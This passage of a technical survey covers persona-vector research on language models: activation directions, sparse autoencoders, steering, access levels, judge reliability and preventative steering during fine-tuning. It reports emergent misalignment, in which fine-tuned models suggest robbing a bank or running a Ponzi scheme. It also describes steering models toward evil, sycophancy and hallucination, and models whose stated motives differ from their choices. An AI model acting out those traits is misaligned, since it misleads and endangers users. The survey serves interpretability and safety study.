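# Persona research methods that require access to a language model's internals

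## Activations, directions and levels of access

After training, a large language model usually writes in the voice of a particular character, which researchers call a persona. By default this is a polite assistant, but users can ask for a different one. A persona has traits, which are dispositions that show across many topics, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or a tendency to make things up. Researchers can study a persona by talking to the model and reading its replies, or by working with the numbers the model computes to produce each reply. In the second approach, they look for a numerical pattern that goes with a trait, track it while the model runs, and strengthen or weaken it to see whether the character changes.

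Most of this work dates from 2025 and 2026. A chat interface doesn't give enough access for it, so researchers outside the AI companies have mostly worked on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

### What a transformer computes

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind today's main chat assistants, that list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. An activation is a list of 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3 8B.

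Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write one layer's work roughly like this:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Attention carries information from one token position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

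A model's weights are the parameters, often billions of them, that it learns in training and that determine what each layer computes. They stay the same from one conversation to the next, while activations are computed anew for every token. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes the weights. Steering changes the activations and leaves the weights as they are. It can work at a single layer because each layer adds its output to the residual stream without replacing what is already there. Whatever a researcher adds at layer 16 is therefore still available to later layers, unless one of them cancels it.

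### Why a trait might be a direction

An activation with 4,096 entries is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept can correspond to a direction. If it does, the activation's distance along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and moving the activation along it should change what the model writes. There is little reason to expect a single entry to represent a trait. Barez and colleagues explain that nothing in the residual stream's arithmetic makes individual entries special, so a concept may lie along any direction in the space.

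The idea appeared earlier in work on word vectors, where subtracting "queen" from "king" gave nearly the same vector as subtracting "woman" from "man". This pattern holds less widely than its fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors gave the right answer to 75% of such analogies on the original kind of test, but under 30% on a larger one.

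In language models, the strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a straight direction, is false. Transformers represent the days of the week as a circle, for instance. The weak form, that some features are directions, has support from cases collected by Lee and colleagues, including sycophancy, hallucination and refusal. Results also depend heavily on how the researcher defines the feature. In a model trained on the board game Othello, a linear test that distinguished black from white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while one that distinguished "my piece" from "your piece" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a direction has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, definition and set of test data, so a claim about an "evil" direction needs to specify all four.

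The simplest way to find a trait's direction is the difference in means. The researcher averages the activations from answers that show the trait, averages those from answers that do not, and subtracts the second average from the first. Topic, grammar and length should cancel out if they vary in the same way in both groups. The result reflects whatever differs systematically between the groups, which the researcher hopes is the trait.

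### A worked example in three dimensions

Imagine a model whose activations have three entries. Rude answers average (2, 1, 0) at some layer and other answers average (0, 1, 1). The direction is

v = (2, 1, 0) − (0, 1, 1) = (2, 0, −1).

The middle entry has dropped out, since it averaged 1 in both groups. Now the model processes a new token, with activation h = (1, 3, 1). To find how far h lies along v, multiply matching entries and add them up:

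h · v = (1 × 2) + (3 × 0) + (1 × −1) = 1.

A score of 1 means little alone. On the same measure the rude average scores 4 and the other average scores −1, so the new activation lies two fifths of the way from ordinary to rude. (Strictly, the projection is this score divided by the length of v, which is √5 or about 2.24. That gives 0.45, and the comparison comes out the same.)

Steering with strength 0.5 adds half of v:

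h + 0.5v = (1, 3, 1) + (1, 0, −0.5) = (2, 3, 0.5).

The first entry has risen by 1, the third has fallen by 0.5, and the second, whatever it encodes, is still 3. The score is now 3.5, nine tenths of the way from the ordinary average to the rude average. A strength of −0.5 would have given (0, 3, 1.5) and a score of −1.5, slightly below the ordinary average.

The general formula for steering is h + c·v, where h is the activation, v is the trait's direction and c is the strength. A negative c steers away from the trait. Steering always changes the activation's score along v, but it doesn't guarantee, for example, a ruder reply. To check for that, the researcher has to compare text generated with and without steering.

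In the example, the added vector is about a third as long as the activation itself, which is large. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) expresses c as a fraction of the typical activation length, so that strengths are comparable across models. Too much strength ruins the text. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky, 2024) computed directions for 179 personality traits in Llama 3 8B. It used a variant of the formula that sets the activation's component along the direction to a multiple of its average in text showing the trait. Multiples of 1.3 to 1.4 worked, but higher ones produced nonsense and much lower ones changed almost nothing.

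Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced steering by simple subtraction in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They subtracted a model's activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love", then added the resulting vector to its activations while it continued other text. Adding a vector about weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%. Earlier steering methods had to search for each vector by optimisation, whereas this one needed only two runs of the model and a subtraction. A single pair of prompts makes a noisy vector, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*.

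### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike a difference in means, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to name a trait first. It is a separate network, trained on activations collected from one place in the model over a large body of text. It processes each activation in three steps.

- **Encode.** It converts the activation into a much longer list of numbers, one for each feature it has learned.
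- **Keep a few.** It sets nearly all of those numbers to zero. Some versions keep only the k largest; others reach the same end through a penalty during training.
- **Rebuild.** Each feature has its own direction. The network multiplies every surviving number by its feature's direction and adds up the results.

In the standard version that Barez and colleagues give, training minimises the squared error between the original and the copy, plus λ times the sum of the feature values. A larger λ forces more of these values to zero, so the copy uses fewer features.

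If the learned set includes the directions (0, 1, 0) and (0.71, 0, 0.71), the activation (1, 3, 1) from earlier is 3 times the first plus about 1.41 times the second, so two active features rebuild it almost perfectly. With only one active feature, the best copy is (0, 3, 0), which loses the first and third entries. Real dictionaries are much larger. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used one with 2.1 million features for a single layer of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

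Researchers work out what a feature means after finding it, mostly by reading the passages on which it is most active, so its label is their interpretation. They can then steer with a chosen feature as before, using its direction as v.

A difference in means always returns a direction, because any two sets of text differ on average in some respect, and that direction may blend several things that happened to occur together. The method needs little text, though. Moskvoretskii and colleagues generated 100 answers per persona before filtering. A sparse autoencoder needs activations from a huge amount of text. It can find a character that nobody thought to look for, but it may have no single feature for the trait of interest. Barez and colleagues describe features that duplicate one another, and general features that fail to activate because a more specific one has absorbed their direction.

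### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad advice also causes it. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on wrong answers about car maintenance that suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) define emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour caused by fine-tuning, on prompts and in content outside the training topic, that is not just a loss of ability. This definition excludes a model that is trained on bad medical advice and just gives more bad medical advice.

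Fine-tuning on harmless data can also produce misaligned answers. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports that after fine-tuning on unusual aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned. That is close to some published rates for fine-tuning on deliberately insecure code, so a low rate alone is weak evidence of how bad the training data was.

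### How an AI judge scores answers

Nearly every number in this research comes from a judge, a second language model that reads a question and an answer and returns a score from 0 to 100. To score a trait, the judge is given a description of it, and a high score means the answer shows the trait. On the alignment scale, a low score means the answer is misaligned. Many researchers refine the score by averaging the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using its single reply. In an example from *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), a judge puts probability 0.4 on "75", 0.3 on "80" and 0.2 on "70", which gives a weighted average of about 75.6.

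The judge also scores coherence, which is whether the answer makes sense as a reply to the question. The prompt printed in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) assigns 0 to text that is not valid English, 50 to a confused ramble and 100 to clear understanding, and an answer can be completely wrong and still score 100. Steering experiments need this score because a judge that looks only for harmful content may mark incoherent text as misaligned, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out, and the misalignment rate then rises whenever fluency drops. Researchers usually count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Wang and colleagues instead choose a steering strength for each feature that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

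Judges agree with people more on easy cases than on ordinary ones. *Steering at the Source* (2026) had three people compare pairs in which the judge had scored one answer above 80 for the trait and the other between 10 and 30. They agreed with the judge 97% of the time on humour and every time on passion. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) used a harder test, with 120 answers from a range of layers and steering strengths. Agreement was 94.8% among the human raters and 78.55% between them and the judge. The correlation with the judge was weakest for a "frustrated" persona, at about 0.65 to 0.70.

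Domingues and colleagues add that the rate of emergent misalignment changes substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or cut-off, and that many studies use fewer than fifty questions. It is reasonably safe to draw conclusions from large differences within one study under one judge, but mostly not from comparing percentages across papers.

### Seven levels of access

What a researcher can do depends on which operations the model's owner permits.

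| Level | What the researcher can do | Use in persona research |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Send text and read replies | Prompt for a persona, question it, score the replies with a judge |
| Output probabilities | See how likely the model makes each candidate next token | Measure how far it leans towards a sycophantic option, without sampling many replies |
| Fine-tuning service | Upload examples, on which the provider trains a private copy | Produce an emergently misaligned model and study what it writes |
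| Reading activations | Record the residual stream at chosen layers | Compute a difference in means, project new answers onto it, train a sparse autoencoder |
| Writing activations | Change the stream while the model runs | Steer, and so test whether a direction affects the trait |
| Full weights | Download the parameters and train or edit them by any procedure | Add a vector during fine-tuning, or remove a direction from the weights for good |
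| Training checkpoints | Load copies of the weights saved at stages of training | Trace when a trait's direction forms |

Policy papers use coarser labels. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access (queries and outputs only), grey-box access (some internal information) and white-box access (everything, including weights). It does not count fine-tuning among the things grey-box access allows, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access and custom training objectives as white-box access. A reader therefore can't tell from the term "grey-box access" alone whether someone could compute a persona vector.

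The levels of access in the table are also not strictly ordered. A fine-tuning service lets customers change a model's character without seeing its activations. Providers can also withdraw these services. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026, and according to its *Deprecations* page, active customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Their existing tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the underlying base model.

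Moving from reading activations to changing them is the step in access that most strengthens a conclusion. A researcher with read-only access may find that rude answers score high along v, but this could also happen if v tracked short sentences and rude answers were short. Adding v to the activations and checking whether the replies turn rude is a much better test. In principle, this does not require handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider can run any procedure on the model through an interface but cannot copy its parameters.

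Checkpoints are the rarest of the seven. Researchers need them to tell whether a model's traits come from pretraining, the long first phase on general text, or from the later training that turns the model into an assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 17 public checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and looked for vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. An unfinished model does not follow instructions about its character, so they had it continue stories about someone called Alex who had the trait or its opposite. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist earlier, but the method needs coherent text, which the earliest checkpoints cannot write.

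The traits emerged at different points in training. The evil vector reached its full steering effect after roughly 12 billion tokens of text, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished assistant when the researchers added them to it. The same qualitative pattern appeared in a second open model, Apertus-8B. In these two models, later training seems to have strengthened or weakened existing traits more than it created new ones.

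## How persona vectors are extracted, and what 53 of them showed

Researchers can extract a persona vector from a finished assistant by instructing it directly to show the trait, so they do not need stories about Alex. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi, Henry Sleight, Owain Evans and Jack Lindsey introduced the standard method in July 2025 in *Persona Vectors*. The method is based on the difference in means from the rudeness example, but language models do most of the preparation. The researcher supplies a description of a trait, and the pipeline returns a direction. Many groups have since reused the method and described its steps.

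### From a description to a vector

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built vectors for ten traits, such as "outgoing" and "careless", which are the opposite ends of the five dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality. They gave a description of each trait to a strong language model, which wrote five pairs of opposed system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts), forty questions and a scoring guide for the judge. They used half the questions to extract the vector and the other half to test it.

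For empathy, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) used one prompt that asked for compassion and genuine care, and an opposite prompt that told the model to stick to facts and treat the person's feelings as irrelevant. One question described a close friend who had unexpectedly lost a job and asked how the model would offer support. Ten prompts and forty questions gave 400 answers from Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model. Other groups sample more heavily. The original pipeline draws ten answers for each combination of prompt and question, according to *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026).

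A model told to be cruel may refuse or answer kindly, and averaging those answers with the cruel ones would make the direction represent cruelty less accurately. A judge therefore scores every answer for the trait. Karny and colleagues kept answers to the positive prompts if they scored above 50, and answers to the negative prompts if they scored below 50. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) also dropped answers that scored below 50 for coherence.

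The pipeline in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) discards refusals, but uses the unfiltered answers if fewer than five remain on either side. This happened only for "evil", so that vector may partly reflect the difference between refusing and answering.

For each answer that passed, the researcher records the residual stream at every layer and averages it over the answer's tokens. Subtracting one group's mean from the other's then gives one vector per layer. The averages exclude the system prompt's tokens, but attention can carry information from the prompt into the answer, so a vector may contain some trace of the instruction to act a certain way as well as of the behavior itself.

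Feng and colleagues' vectors still scored well when a small model wrote the prompts. They averaged 9.60 out of 10 on a personality benchmark with prompts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 8.93 with prompts from a Qwen model of about a billion parameters. An outside researcher can therefore run the whole procedure on open-weight models.

### Choosing a layer and a strength

Most layers are poor places to add a persona vector. Feng and colleagues added their vectors to Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 28 layers, at layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. The average trait score was 71.4 at layer 20 and below 57 at each of the others. The score for "careless" was 84.4 at layer 20 and below 18 at the other four. The best layer differs between models, so researchers either run a test like this or, as Wu and Henriksson did, pick a layer near the middle.

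Researchers look for a strength at which the trait shows clearly and the text still makes sense. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, tried strengths from −5 to 5 on Qwen2.5-7B. Towards the extremes, the answers became less varied, the stated reasoning stopped matching the final choice, and the text occasionally switched between English and Chinese. They did most of their analysis between −3 and 3. These numbers do not carry over to other traits or models, because each difference in means has its own length.

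### Monitoring by projection

A finished vector can serve as a measuring instrument. The researcher projects an activation onto it:

score = (a · v) / |v|

Here a is the activation and |v| is the length of the vector. This calculation gave 0.45 in the three-dimensional example. It requires only read access to activations and does not change the model's output.

Karny and colleagues used a user's system prompt to predict a chatbot's character before any conversation took place. They projected the activation at the prompt's last token onto eight trait vectors, which gave a score for each trait. To test the scores, they had a language model write 25 system prompts per trait, five at each of five requested levels of the trait. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement,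 and 34% for hallucination (making things up).

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers chose the layer that gave the best fit on these same prompts, and they compared the scores with the level requested, which may differ from how the chatbot then behaved. They also noticed that shorter prompts produced larger scores even when the meaning was the same.

Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, took a projection at every step while four open-weight models worked through exam questions. Their vectors represented eight styles of reasoning, including a planner and a verifier. The projections helped predict whether the final answer was right, but projections onto random directions did about as well. The researchers also had another model label each paragraph with its main style. The projections beat guesses based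 on label frequency at matching those labels in only two of the four models. The vectors evidently picked up something about the reasoning, but their names may not describe it.

### Steering

Adding the vector is the stronger test, although a vector that steers well need not be the only one that would. Feng and colleagues report these trait scores for Qwen2.5-7B, steered at layer 20:

| Trait | Strength −1 | Unsteered | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
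|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Scores for "outgoing" and "careless" rise steeply when their vectors are added. The score for "dependable" starts so high that it has almost no room to rise, though subtracting the vector lowers it. The score for "self-interested" hardly changes, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. Three human experts rated 200 answers across the ten traits, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.91 on average, so the pattern is unlikely to come from the judge alone.

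A judge only reads text, and what a model writes about its motives can differ from what it chooses. Sun and Zhang had the model play economic games, where every answer ends in a definite move. In the dictator game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give away. The model gave $15 on average without steering, and up to $55 with an altruism vector added at strength 3. Subtracting the vector had little effect, and at strengths beyond −2 it made the model give more, so selfishness may not simply be the reverse of altruism in the model.

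In a game about compensating someone for a loss, raising the altruism vector's strength from 0 to 5 tripled the judge's altruism ratings but increased the amount the model offered by only 50%. In a game about trusting a partner after a betrayal, the judge rated the model's answers as more forgiving as the forgiveness vector's strength rose, but the model's choices became less forgiving.

Steering can also damage answers in ways unrelated to the trait. Wu and Henriksson steered three models with seven vectors, at strength 2 or −2, while the models answered school exam questions. In Qwen3-4B, subtracting any of the seven lowered the quality of the answers, even when the subtraction should have made the model more factual or more serious. Some steered answers contained fabricated evidence or contradicted themselves. In Qwen3-32B, which is eight times larger, the same strengths had no statistically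 significant effect on quality.

Subtraction can work well on an unwanted trait. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, subtracted sycophancy and hallucination vectors from three models as they answered. At the highest strength, trait expression fell below 6% in every case, and coherence stayed above 89% in all but one. The exception was hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, where coherence fell to 40%. (Preventative steering, the main subject of their paper, adds the vector during fine-tuning instead.)

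### Fifty-three traits in two models

Feng and colleagues' table includes traits that respond to steering, one that is present without it and one that resists it. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) looked for these three outcomes across 53 traits by measuring how each trait responds when a researcher adds its vector. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which is mainly about role vectors, computed vectors for a larger set of 240 traits to see how the traits relate to one another.

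The traits come from four domains. The clinician domain covers a therapist's behaviour, such as empathy or premature reassurance. The elementary-education domain covers qualities of a teacher of young children, such as patience. The agentic domain covers dispositions that matter when a model carries out tasks, such as resourcefulness. The generic domain covers everything else, including sycophancy, sarcasm and the five standard personality dimensions.

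The researchers extracted a vector for each trait in Qwen3-8B and in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They added each vector at strengths of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, usually at five to seven layers, and had gpt-oss-20b score the answers from 0 to 100. The label depends on the baseline, which is the average score without steering, and the gain, which is the score at strength 2.5 minus the score at strength 0, averaged over the layers.

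- A trait is natural if its baseline is at least 70 and its gain is at most 10.
- It is steerable if its baseline is below 70 and its gain is at least 10, with scores trending upwards at one layer or more.
- It is intractable if its baseline is below 70 and its gain is at most 10, or if the procedure cannot produce a usable signal, for instance because the model refuses to write examples of the trait.

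| Domain | Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic (9 traits) | Qwen3-8B | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Agentic (9 traits) | gpt-oss-20b | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Elementary education (8 traits) | Qwen3-8B | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Elementary education (8 traits) | gpt-oss-20b | 7 | 1 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Clinician (17 traits) | Qwen3-8B | 6 | 10 | 1 | 18.4 |
| Clinician (17 traits) | gpt-oss-20b | 6 | 10 | 1 | 11.6 |
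| Generic (19 traits) | Qwen3-8B | 3 | 16 | 0 | 21.4 |
| Generic (19 traits) | gpt-oss-20b | 7 | 7 | 4, plus "evil" | 11.3 |

"Evil" has its own entry because gpt-oss-20b refused to write the positive examples that the standard procedure averages. Zeng and colleagues found a working direction for it by other means, which suggests that a trait can be "intractable" more because of the procedure than because of the model.

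All nine agentic traits were natural in both models, and so were most of the teaching traits. The traits with the largest gains were mostly exaggerated or undesirable styles. Hyperbole had the largest average gain in both models, at 42 points in Qwen3-8B and 46 in gpt-oss-20b. Impoliteness and hallucination were also near the top in Qwen3-8B, as were excessive validation and sycophancy in gpt-oss-20b.

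The agentic result reflects how the models describe their conduct. One question told the model that a fellow agent had stopped work shortly before a deadline and asked how it would proceed. A high score means that the reply sounded resourceful, but as Sun and Zhang's games showed, the model may not act that way.

### The psychologist's judgments

Zeng and colleagues also asked a board-certified psychologist, who had not seen the steering results, which of the 17 clinician traits were desirable. The psychologist marked seven. Six were natural in both models: empathy, rupture recognition (noticing strain in the relationship with a patient), emotional containment, accountability, epistemic humility and trustworthiness. The seventh, an exploratory stance, was not natural, and the psychologist considered it desirable only in moderation. None of the ten undesirable traits were natural. The models'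 defaults therefore matched the psychologist's judgment on 16 of the 17 traits.

The result shows that both models write like a well-mannered therapist by default, but one expert's agreement adds little to that. Names such as "over-pathologizing" and "boundary-violating" already identify those traits as faults, so most readers would have sorted the list in much the same way. The six natural traits are also the same six that Zeng and colleagues had grouped as desirable norms when justifying their inventory.

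### How firm the labels are

The cutoffs of 70 and 10 are arbitrary. Zeng and colleagues report that moving the baseline cutoff to 65 or 75 changed no labels, while moving the gain cutoff to 5 or 15 changed up to ten per model, nearly a fifth of the inventory. The differences between domains persisted, with agentic traits still almost entirely natural and the generic domain still the most steerable. The label on any single trait is less reliable, and the published labels do not always follow the written rules. For example, "Optimistic" is labeled steerable in gpt-oss-20b with a baseline of 76.0 and a gain of 10.3, although a steerable trait should have a baseline below 70.

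The gain is hard to interpret because scores stop at 100. A trait that starts at 92 can gain at most 8 points, so it will be classed as natural whatever effect its vector has. Subtracting the vector might still change its score a lot. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, "calm" fell from 96.1 to 54.8 at strength −1, but Zeng and colleagues did not test negative strengths systematically.

Averaging over layers also hides strong effects. At strength 1, Feng and colleagues' "nervous" vector raised the score from 13.0 to 45.5 at layer 20. The average gain over all five layers they tried would be 10.5, barely enough to count as steerable.

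Coherence is not part of the rules either. Zeng and colleagues list humour among gpt-oss-20b's most natural traits, although adding the humour vector lowered the model's humour score by 27 points on average. That drop meets the condition that the gain be "at most 10", but it suggests a faulty vector or too strong a push. Comparing each vector with random vectors of the same length would show how much of its gain comes from disturbing the model in any direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran such controls on their four traits, but Zeng and colleagues did not.

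The judge is another weakness, because gpt-oss-20b graded its own answers as well as those of Qwen3-8B. Zeng and colleagues compared it with GPT-4.1-mini on answers from a third model and found similar curves, but only for evil, hallucination and sycophancy. That is weak evidence of how well it scores rupture recognition or epistemic humility. A cutoff of 10 points also requires precise scoring, which is hard for any judge. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) treats judges' scores as unreliable at fine resolution and uses them only to sort answers into three groups. Even then, people would have rejected about a fifth of the answers its judge accepted.

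These results come from only two models, both small by current standards. Patterns that appear in both, such as the natural agentic traits, are the safest to rely on. The contrast between the models in the generic domain could come from size, training or the companies' different choices about character. Larger models may also need stronger steering to produce a comparable map, since the same strength had little effect on answer quality in Wu and Henriksson's 32-billion-parameter model.

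### Combining two traits

If traits were independent directions, adding two vectors should produce both traits. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of the 19 generic traits in Qwen3-8B, adding both vectors at layer 20 with a strength of 2.5 each. They compared each trait's score with the highest score its vector had reached alone. They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither lost more than 20 points, dominant if one trait scored at least 50 while the other lost more than 20, and destructive if both lost more than 20.

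| Type of pair | Pairs | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| All pairs | 171 | 64 | 67 | 40 |

Agreeableness and conscientiousness combined well, while anger and evil, or evil and sarcasm, undermined each other. The angle between two vectors poorly predicted how well they would combine. Destructive pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.24, against 0.13 for constructive ones, rather than pointing in opposite directions as one might expect.

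Zeng and colleagues conclude that a natural trait acts as an anchor, since no pair containing one was destructive. The evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests, because all 51 of those pairs involve the same three natural traits. A natural trait also scores high without a vector, so it is not surprising that it usually still does when another trait's vector is added. Two vectors at full strength push the activation further than either does alone, so some of the answers from destructive pairs may be broken text.

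Other tests of combined vectors are fairly consistent with this. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tried several ways of applying two vectors at once. Every method reduced trait expression by at least 15%, many outputs were somewhat incoherent, and one trait often dominated. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that vectors often interfere when simply added together, and proposes a sequential method to prevent this so that each trait can still be controlled independently.

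Feng and colleagues are more optimistic. When they held "outgoing" at strength 1 and varied "compassionate" from −1 to 2, extraversion moved by at most 1.2 points, while agreeableness fell by up to 5.7 and rose by up to 7.4. But "compassionate" has a baseline of 90.8 in that model, so it resembles one of Zeng and colleagues' natural traits, and the results from Zeng and colleagues also suggest that such a pair would avoid collapse. Feng and colleagues also used lower strengths.

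### Why Zeng and colleagues prefer a map to sliders

Zeng and colleagues argue that their results poorly fit the way researchers often describe a persona vector, as a slider that turns one trait up or down. In Qwen3-8B, 25 of the 53 traits were natural or intractable, and in 107 of the 171 pairs at least one trait lost more than 20 points. They propose using the vectors to diagnose a model instead. A plot of each trait's baseline against its gain groups natural traits in one corner and steerable ones in another. An auditor can use the plot to see which behaviours a model shows without steering, and which it doesn't ordinarily show but can easily be steered into.

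Making such a map takes roughly 10 to 13 hours per trait on a single GPU, so Zeng and colleagues also tested a shortcut. They scored the model's unsteered answers to 20 to 40 questions and labeled a trait natural if the average was at least 70, intractable if the model refused to produce positive examples, and steerable otherwise. The shortcut agreed with the full test on 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b.

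The shortcut uses no vectors and could run through a chat interface. In nine of its ten disagreements with the full test, the shortcut labelled a trait steerable and the full test labelled it natural. For these two models, a researcher could therefore classify most of the traits without access to activations, and would need the vectors mainly to find out how far each trait moves and which traits interfere with each other.

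## Adding a trait vector during fine-tuning to keep the trait out

The experiments so far steer models after training. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues also steered models while fine-tuning them on data that would normally teach a bad trait. They added the trait's vector during fine-tuning and removed it afterward, which left the model with less of the trait than ordinary fine-tuning did. They called this preventative steering.

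### Why adding the trait can keep it out

Fine-tuning runs the model on example answers and computes a loss, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the tokens in those answers. An algorithm called the optimiser then makes small changes to the weights to lower the loss. If the example answers are rude, moving the activations further along the rude direction makes those answers more probable. The weights therefore change to produce such activations, often on unrelated questions too.

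In preventative steering, the researcher adds c·v, a multiple of the trait vector, to the residual stream at every token of every training example, often at a single layer. If the trait is rudeness, the added vector already shifts the activations towards rudeness, so changing the weights to produce the same shift reduces the loss by less than it otherwise would. The model can still learn whatever else the examples contain, such as facts or a format. After training, the researcher stops adding the vector and keeps the new weights.

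In the earlier three-dimensional example, ordinary answers scored −1 along v and rude answers scored 4. Adding v once raises any score by 5. Suppose training on rude answers changes the weights until the score is 4 and has no other effect.

| Strength c during training | Score before any learning | Change learned by the weights | Score once the vector is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −6 | +10 | 9 |
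| 0 (ordinary training) | −1 | +5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | +2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 9 | −5 | −6 |

At strength 1, the vector supplies all the rudeness needed to fit the training data, so the weights learn none. At strength 2, it supplies too much, so the weights learn to offset the excess, and the finished model is less rude than the original. Subtracting the vector during training has the opposite effect, because the weights must learn enough rudeness to fit the data and also offset the subtraction.

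Steering at answer time applies the correction after fine-tuning instead of during it. The researcher fine-tunes normally, the weights learn the full +5, and subtracting v from every activation while the model answers brings the score back to −1. In theory, this equals preventative steering at strength 1. However, the model now runs with a correction that was absent when its weights were learned, whereas a preventatively steered model runs unmodified after training. The correction also applies to every token, including those where rudeness was unlikely, so if v overlaps with something useful, every answer loses some of it. Activation capping, a later method, intervenes only when an activation leaves a set range.

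The idea predates persona vectors. In *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* (2023), Zhou, Lu and colleagues trained a small set of extra parameters on 100 harmful examples until switching them on made Llama-2-7B-Chat answer harmfully. They kept these "security vectors" on but frozen while fine-tuning the rest of the model, then switched them off. With this method, the model could train on 1,000 harmful examples without becoming harmful, and it still learned a new task from data mixed in with them. Preventative steering replaces the trained parameters with a difference in mean activations.

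### Testing the explanation

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) directly measured whether training on evil answers pushes a model's activations towards the "evil" vector. For each token, they used the gradient of the loss to find the direction in which a small change to the activation would lower the loss fastest, and compared that direction with the "evil" vector at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B. Without steering, the average cosine similarity was 0.012, a slight push towards evil. With the vector added at strength 2, it was −0.021, a push away from evil. Adding a random vector of the same length did not reverse the push towards evil.

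After training, the steered model's activations, measured without the vector, were 7.0 units further from evil than the original model's, which is the overshoot in the bottom row of the table. Ordinary training had moved the activations 5.7 units towards evil.

The overshoot complicates the usual explanation, that the vector accounts for the trait in the data and leaves less to learn. If that were all, the loss on evil answers should fall when the vector is present. Grant and colleagues found that it fell only at low strengths, reached its minimum at 0.75, and at strength 2 was higher than with no vector at all. Yet the evil score after training kept falling, from about 92 with no vector to 63.3 at strength 1, 33.3 at strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9. The chain rule links the two measurements:

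dL/dc = sum over tokens of (gradient at that token · v)

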